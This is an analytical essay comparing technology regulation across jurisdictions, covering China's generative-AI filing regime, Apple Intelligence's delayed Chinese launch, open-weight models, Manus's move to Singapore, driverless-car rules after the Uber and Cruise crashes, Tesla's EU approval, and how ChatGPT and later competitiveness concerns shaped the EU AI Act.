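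The 50% figure for China also can't be compared with the 43% of American workers who use AI in their jobs, because it includes pensioners, students and people who use a chatbot only at home. Of Chinese users, 32.5%, or roughly 230 million people, use generative AI for work summaries, minutes or presentations (Zheng 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*). If they were all employed, they would make up about 31% of China's workforce of some 730 million, close to the average of 32% in the six European countries. This calculation is crude, because some of them are students and it leaves out people who use AI at work only for other tasks. But it suggests that use outside work contributes a lot to China's high total. Zheng also reports that over 30% of Chinese manufacturers above a certain size use AI. This doesn't show whether China is ahead of the EU, where the share is 20%, because the EU figure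 covers all industries and includes many smaller firms.

### Did approval slow adoption?

China's approval requirement almost certainly delayed chatbot launches in 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on August 31, two weeks after China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so for most of that year people there had no officially available chatbot of the kind Americans were using.

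After that, the share of China's population using generative AI rose from 17% to more than half in eighteen months while the approval requirement stayed in place, so something other than the rules must have driven the growth. The most likely cause is better free chatbots, such as DeepSeek's, which became very popular at the start of 2025. The requirement could still have kept use lower than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can measure that because there are no figures for China without the requirement.

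Approval in China seems compatible with fast adoption. One possible reason is that the rules target a model's output. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang write that the Measures particularly address the safety and security of content. A company can meet such rules by filtering questions and answers, without making the model any less capable. Meta's delay in Europe came from doubts about whether it could lawfully train on people's posts, which filtering can't resolve. Another possible reason is that the Chinese tests have a numerical pass mark, so a company knows roughly what it has to meet, although an official still judges whether an answer about politics is acceptable.

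The exemptions help to explain business use, since a factory or laboratory needs no filing for a model that the public never sees. But most of the 700 million users use public services that the Measures cover, so the exemptions can't explain that number. The easier registration for apps built on filed models is more relevant to public use. In September and October 2026 alone, 224 apps registered this way, compared with 133 that completed a full filing.

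Chinese officials also want people to use AI. Zheng describes a national plan called "AI Plus" and supporting policies from many ministries, and China Daily mentions guidelines for bringing AI into education, commerce and health care. Beijing's officials boasted that their city had filed more models than any other. A city office competing for the most filings has a reason to be quick, unlike a drug regulator, which gets blamed for a bad approval and gets little credit for a quick one. Officials naturally credit their own policies, so their accounts cannot show how much of the growth came from this promotion.

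The last explanation is that the home market is largely closed to foreign rivals. This makes the approval process easier for Chinese companies, because foreign rivals can't take their customers while they wait. The closed market could explain why people use chatbots so much only indirectly, by encouraging Chinese companies to invest more in products for the home market. Its direct effect is to leave people with fewer chatbots to choose from.

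Of these, the content focus and the quick, fairly predictable procedure seem the most convincing for consumer chatbots. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how Americans who oppose AI rules often cite the race with China. Chinese companies, however, need an approval before launch that their American competitors don't.

### Signs that the rules are a burden

The filing totals leave out companies that found the process too much trouble and those that launched without it. A CAC campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. That is over six times the number of services and apps that had completed a filing or registration by the end of October. The digest doesn't break down the 14,000, and many of the products may have broken other rules, such as those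 on labels. But if even a modest share had skipped the filing, some of China's fast deployment bypassed the approval system.

Chinese authorities have also issued around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily. One set, on chatbots that imitate human companions, took effect in July 2026. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a chatbot of that kind. Companies may find the new requirements hard to meet, or few may have applied by then.

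None of these figures measures the cost of compliance. A large company such as Alibaba can spread the cost of writing thousands of test questions over hundreds of millions of users, while a start-up with its own model can't. The start-up can avoid most of the work by building on Alibaba's model, so the rules probably favour companies whose models are already filed. Websites similarly kept their largest suppliers after the GDPR.

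### Apple's wait

Apple Intelligence is the clearest case of a long delay. It reached Americans in October 2024 but was still unavailable in China at the start of December 2026. Apple had confirmed a release for that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026), which would make the wait about 26 months.

Because China restricts foreign AI technology, Apple had to find Chinese partners (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026). Its partners are Alibaba and Baidu (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). On July 15, 2026, the CAC announced that Apple's service had completed its filing, one of seven on-phone services it listed that day (Zhang, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). Apple then needed a second clearance from the industry ministry, which licenses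 phones to connect to the network. The ministry's records showed a renewed licence for one iPhone, dated September 29, that now lists the filed AI models (China Daily, 2026, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*).

Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which appear to be a date. If so, Apple's file goes back to June 2025, thirteen months before the CAC's announcement. The average in Beijing is two months, but the comparison is rough because Apple filed in Shanghai and its service is unusual in combining a foreign company's software with Chinese models. Political tension between China and the United States may also have contributed to the delay.

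The Chinese version uses Alibaba's Qwen model instead of ChatGPT, sends requests to servers in China, and downloads a filter for forbidden content to the phone. MacDailyNews reports that iPhones sold in mainland China keep this version even when their owners travel abroad. Apple evidently finds it worthwhile to maintain a separate product for China, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to do, and iPhones sold elsewhere don't have the filter.

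The December release does not include Siri AI, which Apple withheld from both mainland China and the EU in June, according to TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026). Unlike users in the EU, users in China can't avoid the restrictions by using a Mac, and even the simpler Apple Intelligence features need separate clearance for Macs and iPads. Apple would probably also have to rebuild Siri AI with a Chinese model in place of Google's Gemini before applying for approval.

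Apple's long absence shows that approval can keep a foreign product out for years. But the absence did little to stop people in China from using AI, because iPhone owners there could meanwhile install Qwen or DeepSeek as ordinary apps.

### Open weights as a way around national rules

Several Chinese companies also reach users abroad without launching a product there, by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have each released very large models this way.

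A company in Milan can download DeepSeek's model and run it on a server in Italy despite the Italian data protection authority's restriction on the chatbot. The restriction doesn't apply to this use, and none of the company's data goes to China. The company becomes responsible for obeying the GDPR when it uses the model. DeepSeek has no Italian service for the authority to block, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

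A developer that takes this route still has legal duties in some places. The AI Act treats a model offered for download in the EU as placed on the market there. It exempts free, open models from only some duties, and the exemption does not cover models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. These duties are hard to enforce, however. Removing a model from one website leaves copies on others, and a developer with no European office or revenue has little to lose from a European fine, so the expected penalty for launching is close to zero.

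It is unclear whether companies publish weights for this reason, because open weights also attract developers and publicity, and let people use a Chinese model without trusting a Chinese company with their data. There is little evidence on how widely foreigners use the models. Zheng reports that Chinese teams made the top six models in a global ranking of use through developers' software. The ranking is unnamed, and the claim comes from a state body's report, so it is hard to know how much of the world's AI use the ranking covers.

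Some of China's content rules may still affect a model's answers after someone downloads it. The download leaves out the app's filters but includes any behavior the developer trained into the model. Users can retrain the model, though few ordinary companies will go to that trouble. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions about Chinese politics that it had been avoiding.

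### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus moved the company itself out of China. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding on its own. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in China and raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* dates the move to June 2025.

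China Money Network writes that reincorporating in Singapore let the parent company bypass American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. Manus was therefore probably trying to escape American rules, and China's chatbot rules probably had little to do with the move. The Interim Measures apply to anyone who serves the public in mainland China, so moving would not have lifted them, and a company that served only foreigners could have ignored them without leaving. The American investment rules depend largely on where a company is based and who owns it, so they are much easier to escape by moving. However, the evidence for this motive is a single news summary, and the explanation is complicated by Benchmark having invested before the move. Manus may have moved to satisfy that investor or to attract later ones.

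Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In January, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment (Business Today, *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers*, 2026). On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that didn't name Meta (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). It acted under a security review system for foreign investment that dates from 2021. Zhou (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026) thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

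By then Meta had already merged Manus's operations into its own, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta had said the deal complied fully with the law. China still treated Manus as Chinese enough to review, though it was based in Singapore, and the companies gave way. On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Users had to back up their work because Manus was deleting data they had generated since December 29, 2025.

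Singapore did not object. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Moving may have freed Manus from the American investment rules, but China could still block its sale to Meta. Other Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American buyer must now expect Beijing to review the sale, wherever their company is registered.

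## Driverless cars in Arizona, California and Europe

Uber avoided a Californian rule in December 2016 by moving its self-driving cars to another state, although Manus could not escape Chinese law by moving to Singapore. Uber had begun testing the Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber sent its cars by truck to Arizona, which required no special permit, according to *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016).

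A state's driving rules apply only on roads in that state, so a company that only wants to test its cars can do so in another state. But a company that wants to sell taxi rides in San Francisco has to follow California's rules, because its customers are there.

### What the two states required

California's permit was not hard to get. It cost $150, and about 20 companies already had one. Permit holders had to train their test drivers, carry $5 million of insurance, and report collisions and how often drivers took over. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, Uber argued that the rule covered only cars that could drive with nobody controlling or monitoring them. Uber planned to have two people in the front seats of each car, CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*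 (2016) reported. In Pollman's terms, Uber first tried categorical arbitrage, then turned to jurisdictional arbitrage when the DMV disagreed.

Arizona registered self-driving cars the same way as other cars. Its governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order supporting their testing in 2015. Automotive Fleet reported that he later promised Uber "open arms and wide open roads". *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) describes Ducey promoting Arizona on social media as an alternative to California.

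California's stricter rules may not explain why Uber moved its driverless cars to Arizona. Uber already had operations there, and according to Fortune (2016), it was unclear whether Uber was reacting to California or following an existing plan. The company also obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, less than three months after leaving, which suggests that the requirements weren't much of a burden.

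### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, says that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39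 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had turned off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely reviewed the recordings of what operators were doing. The other factors the board listed were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department had not overseen testing sufficiently.

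California's permit would probably not have prevented the crash. It did not require a second operator or a plan for managing risk. Uber held a California permit at the time, so the state had let the company test on its roads with the same safety culture.

### What Arizona changed

Arizona required no permit, but Ducey could still suspend Uber's testing, and did so eight days after the crash. Uber, which Arizona had attracted from California, closed its programme in the state that May and left no driverless service there. It sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020.

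Arizona's written rules changed much less. On March 1, 2018, shortly before the crash, Ducey had ordered companies running cars with nobody at the wheel to confirm that the cars could obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system failed. In November 2019 the NTSB criticised the state's "inaction" since the crash. It recommended that Arizona require each company to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the plan before the state granted a permit. A 2021 law put rules similar to Ducey's into statute, including a requirement for companies to plan how police should deal with a driverless car. The law still relied on companies' own statements and didn't create the expert review the NTSB had recommended.

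### Cruise's suspension in California

In 2023, under California's stricter rules, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise denied withholding the footage, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report on the crash to federal regulators.

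Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Phoenix, Austin and Houston. People in Arizona and Texas lost a service their own states still allowed. Cruise returned to the road in spring 2024, starting in Phoenix with human drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The suspension did not end driverless taxis in California, because Cruise's rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its permits.

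### Did Arizona keep its lead?

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service near Phoenix, Arizona, to the general public in October 2020, but California did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. California's law was one reason for the gap of almost three years. Until April 2018 the state did not allow tests without a person in the driver's seat, and paid rides need approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. But Phoenix would have been an easier place to start anyway, because it has dry weather and wide, straight roads.

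By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The table groups by state the Bloomberg fleet figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Most of these figures are minimums, so the shares are approximate.

| State | Main Waymo areas | Cars | Share of at least 3,800 cars | Cars per million residents |
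|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco, Los Angeles | over 2,100 | 55% | 53 |
| Arizona | Phoenix | over 500 | 13% | 66 |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston | over 450 | 12% | 14 |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando | over 250 | 7% | 11 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | over 200 | 5% | 18 |
| Tennessee | Nashville | over 100 | 3% | 14 |

California has more than half the fleet and about four times as many cars as Arizona. Arizona has slightly more cars per resident, though, so it seems to have kept some benefit from its early start. It also has the factory in Mesa where Waymo and the supplier Magna equip cars for the fleet. But light rules can't be the whole explanation, because Texas also had them for years and has far fewer cars per resident.

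*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, and about 357,000 a week in September. Almost half of the miles its cars drove there had no passenger, so the size of a fleet overstates how much people use it. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) cites a report that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year.

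California's approval process no longer seems to delay Waymo much. The state approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and the service opened there at the start of September, at the same time as in Denver and Tampa. Waymo might still have opened in San Diego sooner without the process.

The rules still affected where newer operators launched. Amazon's Zoox first opened to the public in Las Vegas, in September 2025. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a supervisor in the passenger seat. It began offering rides around San Francisco soon afterwards, but with a driver at the wheel because it lacked California's driverless permits.

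### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

The rules for selling a car differ from those for running a driverless taxi. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

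Tesla launched its supervised driving system in the United States before the EU. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. No American federal standard covered this kind of software, so Tesla could send it to customers' cars without asking for approval. It has been available in the United States since the end of 2020, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first EU country to approve it.

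That gap of more than five years overstates the delay, because the 2020 version was an unfinished product for selected customers. RDW also says that the American and European versions are not comparable. RDW examined the system for more than 18 months, so at least three and a half years passed before its review began. Tesla had no standard to build to in Europe until 2024, when the United Nations rule on such systems, which the EU follows, took effect. The wait before the review therefore doesn't mean that Tesla was simply slow to apply.

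Regulators also find faults at different times under the two systems. In the United States, Tesla recalled almost 363,000 cars in February 2023, more than two years after the launch, because the regulator had found that the software could break traffic laws at intersections and respond badly to changes in speed limits. France and Germany raised concerns about speeding before they had approved the software. Tesla cut the amount by which it could exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla also made driver monitoring stricter and changed the software's name from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. French drivers therefore had to wait, but they would get a more cautious version.

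### Whether one Dutch approval opens the rest of Europe

Some of what Tesla's system does is incompatible with existing EU rules, so RDW used an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law (reproduced on the UK's legislation website as *Chapter VII New Technologies or New Concepts*). The manufacturer must show that its product is at least as safe as the normal rules require. One country can then approve the product provisionally, but only for its own territory. Other countries may accept that approval. After a vote by the member states, the European Commission decides whether to authorise the product for the whole EU.

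A country that accepts the Dutch approval doesn't have to repeat the tests, and Slovenia didn't, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. A manufacturer can therefore choose one authority and use its decision in many countries, much as technology companies can under the GDPR, but no other country has to accept that authority's decision before the vote.

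Little evidence suggests that Tesla found a lenient regulator. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW also made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly. But it has not published all its evidence, because some of what manufacturers submit is commercially sensitive.

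By mid-June, RDW said, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is little evidence about fatal crashes, because Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, or about 0.12 deaths per 24 million kilometres. A system several times more dangerous than an average driver could easily cause no deaths over that distance.

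Twelve EU countries had approved Tesla's assisted driving system by late November 2026: the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Italy, whose approval Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla's assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*, was the only one of the EU's largest countries among them.

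Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the population. The twelve are three countries short and have only about 29% of the population. France said on December 4 that it would vote in favour, and Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). If both join the twelve, Tesla will have 14 countries with about 62% of the population and will still need another fairly large country, such as Spain, Poland or Romania, or several small ones.

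The vote had been postponed several times and was due on December 15, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on that date as only a possibility. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission still required safety changes before it would approve the system.

If the Commission formally refuses, the Dutch approval will end six months later. Cars built under it before then could still go on sale in countries that had accepted it. Another postponement would leave the national approvals in place.

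### American crashes in the European argument

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, cited American evidence when it opposed a quick decision. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites two investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. One concerns whether Tesla's software detects when glare or other problems impair its cameras, and the other concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. ETSC also cites a March 2026 finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

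RDW based its approval on European data and said the American version was different. That is a reasonable answer to reports of a software fault, which Tesla may have fixed in the European version. But it answers the NTSB's finding less well, because European drivers are probably just as likely as Americans to stop paying attention when a car seems to drive itself.

Tesla later introduced tighter driver monitoring, which addresses this danger. But France and Germany had raised their own concerns, and France had planned its own tests, so it is unclear how much the American crashes contributed. In June ETSC also wrote to transport ministers in most EU countries, and ETSC (2026) linked its campaign to another crash in the United States.

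A vote in Tesla's favour would also affect the general rules. Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to a new technology as soon as it authorises an exemption. ETSC expects the Commission to propose changes to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in the EU and many other countries. ETSC objects that a closed committee would in effect make policy on assisted driving for everyone. The UK and Japan had wanted to pause work on the regulation.

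This is an unusually direct route from a product to a change in the law. An American company applies to sell a product that the rules don't allow, and if the EU agrees, the Commission has to start changing the rules. By early December the vote had not taken place, so the rules had not changed.

### Britain's law and its unused permits

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It cites no American crash or mileage data. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, recommended such offences in January 2022, more than a year and a half before Cruise's crash, so the offences did not originate as a response to that crash, though they look like one. The Commissions had discussed the Tempe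 crash during their review, so American experience probably had some influence on the law.

In June 2025 the British government brought forward its pilot scheme for driverless taxis to spring 2026, ahead of the full system planned for 2027. It argued mainly that the industry would bring jobs and investment. Ministers knew that Waymo was already carrying passengers in American cities and may have feared falling behind, but that would not mean they based the scheme on Waymo's safety record.

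The permits became available in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use one (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service on September 3 under the ordinary rules for private hire cars, which require a human driver. London's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a year (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). London therefore still had no driverless taxi months after the law had stopped being the main obstacle.

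Local consent may be another obstacle. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for granting it, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and the effect on taxi drivers.

### Later American rules

The link between crashes and rules is clearer within the United States. After investigating the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and it later presented its findings to the Senate. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order gave regulators better information about crashes, but it did not require anyone to assess a company's plans before testing.

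California police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. A law passed in 2024 lets them issue notices to the car's company instead, starting in July 2026.

Texas had long been about as permissive as Arizona, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a driver. This moved it closer to California's approach, although the authorisation still relies largely on statements by the companies. Texas may have learned from California, but Austin residents had also complained in 2023 about Cruise cars blocking their streets.

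## How products launched abroad changed the EU's AI Act

American crash findings have become part of the European debate over Tesla's software, but they have not yet changed a rule. The AI Act is a better test of whether products launched abroad change EU rules, because lawmakers have already rewritten it. They added duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2026 they passed an amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because they worried about American and Chinese competition. The law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, following a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

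The European Commission proposes an EU law, the Council (ministers from the national governments) and the European Parliament each adopt their own version, and negotiators then agree on a final text. Each version is dated, so readers can see what lawmakers had already written when a product appeared.

### What the Council had drafted before ChatGPT

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, whatever model it ran on. It would have imposed strict duties on software that ranks job applicants but none on spam filters. The 108-page text contained the word "chatbot" once, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023).

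This approach left a gap when one company built on another's model. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on a large company's language model would have to answer for the tool's accuracy, but only the large company would know how it had trained the model. The Future of Life Institute and other groups warned about general-purpose AI in a consultation in August 2021, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the later rules, so the account is not neutral, but the Council's drafts confirm that governments noticed the problem early.

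In November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed that selling a general-purpose AI system should not "as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the Act (Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021)). Six months later, France made a proposal to include these systems. Its new articles would impose some duties on systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the makers of those systems would also have to help companies that built on them comply (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022)).

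By late September 2022 the Czech presidency had settled on a version that let the Commission define the duties later, and the Council kept it unchanged (Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*). National ambassadors sent ministers a text dated November 25, five days before ChatGPT's release (Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Ministers adopted their position in December.

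| Date | Event | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Exempt, unless part of a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Some duties for systems that may serve high-risk uses |
| November 25, 2022 | Council's text goes to ministers | Similar duties, with the Commission to define them later |
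| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for the underlying models, written into the law |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

So the Act would probably have had some rules on general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT. But foreign products may already have influenced it before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. In September 2022 it lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and succeeded, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

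### What Parliament added after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In February, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading work on the Act, still told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. On April 17, he and the other lead MEP, Brando Benifei, proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Within 11 days, a small group of MEPs had agreed on rules for "foundation models", Parliament's term for the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

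This is the best evidence that the product changed the law, because the same politician dropped a stated position within about two months. Coulter and Mukherjee attribute the calls for regulation to ChatGPT's popularity. A Musk-backed organisation's open letter warning about advanced AI added to the pressure, and Italy was blocking ChatGPT throughout those 11 days, but the letter and the block were both reactions to the new chatbots.

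Some MEPs wanted to go further and ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk, but the group did neither. It also rejected a proposal to make companies ask rights holders for permission before using their work, on the grounds that this could cripple a young industry. Parliament's Article 28b did not class foundation models as high-risk by default but set separate legal requirements for them (Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023). These included identifying risks early, doing more testing and providing fuller documentation (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024).

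Two studies suggest a smaller role for ChatGPT. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined how Parliament's documents portrayed AI between 2020 and 2024 and found little change after ChatGPT's release (CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Palaskas, in *General-Purpose AI regulation*, reports preliminary findings that MEPs drew on campaign groups and on Parliament's own earlier resolutions. ChatGPT could still have had a large effect on the Act's text. MEPs who had long believed that the EU could and should regulate AI did not need to change their view of the technology to add an article about it, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to apply that view to the models themselves.

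### How national governments softened the rules

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave Europe if the Act overregulated AI, but he backed down within days. The threat to withdraw a popular product did not stop Parliament from keeping the foundation-model rules in the position it adopted three weeks later.

More effective resistance came from inside the EU. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy did not support the proposed approach to foundation models (Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*). By then two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) claims that these two companies and the large American ones captured the negotiations. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not a neutral source, but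 its claim is consistent with the governments' position.

The presidency's compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), combined the two versions. It kept Parliament's idea of regulating models directly, with "only very limited obligations", and let companies show compliance by following codes of practice. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The final law lowered this threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, so the presumption covers more models.

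Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open models are exempt from the first two requirements. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

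The duty to provide a training summary originated in the amendment of April 17, 2023, and the Council's 2022 position contained nothing similar. It is therefore the duty that can be traced to ChatGPT with the most confidence.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on May 7, 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, moved by a year to August 2, 2028. Parliament approved the deal in June and the Council followed. The two institutions signed the law on July 8, and the EU's official journal published it on July 24. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first of these duties would otherwise have begun (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

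The official reason for the delay was that Europe wasn't ready to apply the rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet general duties, such as adequate accuracy, were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The preamble to the European Union regulation says these problems "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties.

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 makes this explanation more credible. It set 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates, but the duties would have started earlier if standards and guidance were ready. The Commission would have had little reason to include an earlier start if it only wanted to delay the rules. Parliament and the Council replaced this option with fixed dates to make the timetable more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU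 'omnibus' deal*. The duties will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished early.

Late standards can't explain the rest of the package. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and gave medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had. It weakened employers' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, so they now have to support staff learning but don't have to guarantee any level of knowledge.

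Worry about Europe's economy explains these changes better. On the day of the deal, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the Omnibus as part of an effort "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The Council's announcement of the final adoption traces that effort to the 2024 reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, two former Italian prime ministers, on Europe's economic weaknesses. By mid-2026 the Commission had put forward ten such packages, including ones on agriculture, defence and chemicals. AI products launched abroad can't explain the changes to farm rules, so the AI Act was changed at least partly as part of a general effort to simplify regulation. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* says competition over AI added to the pressure, but also calls the time pressure partly self-inflicted.

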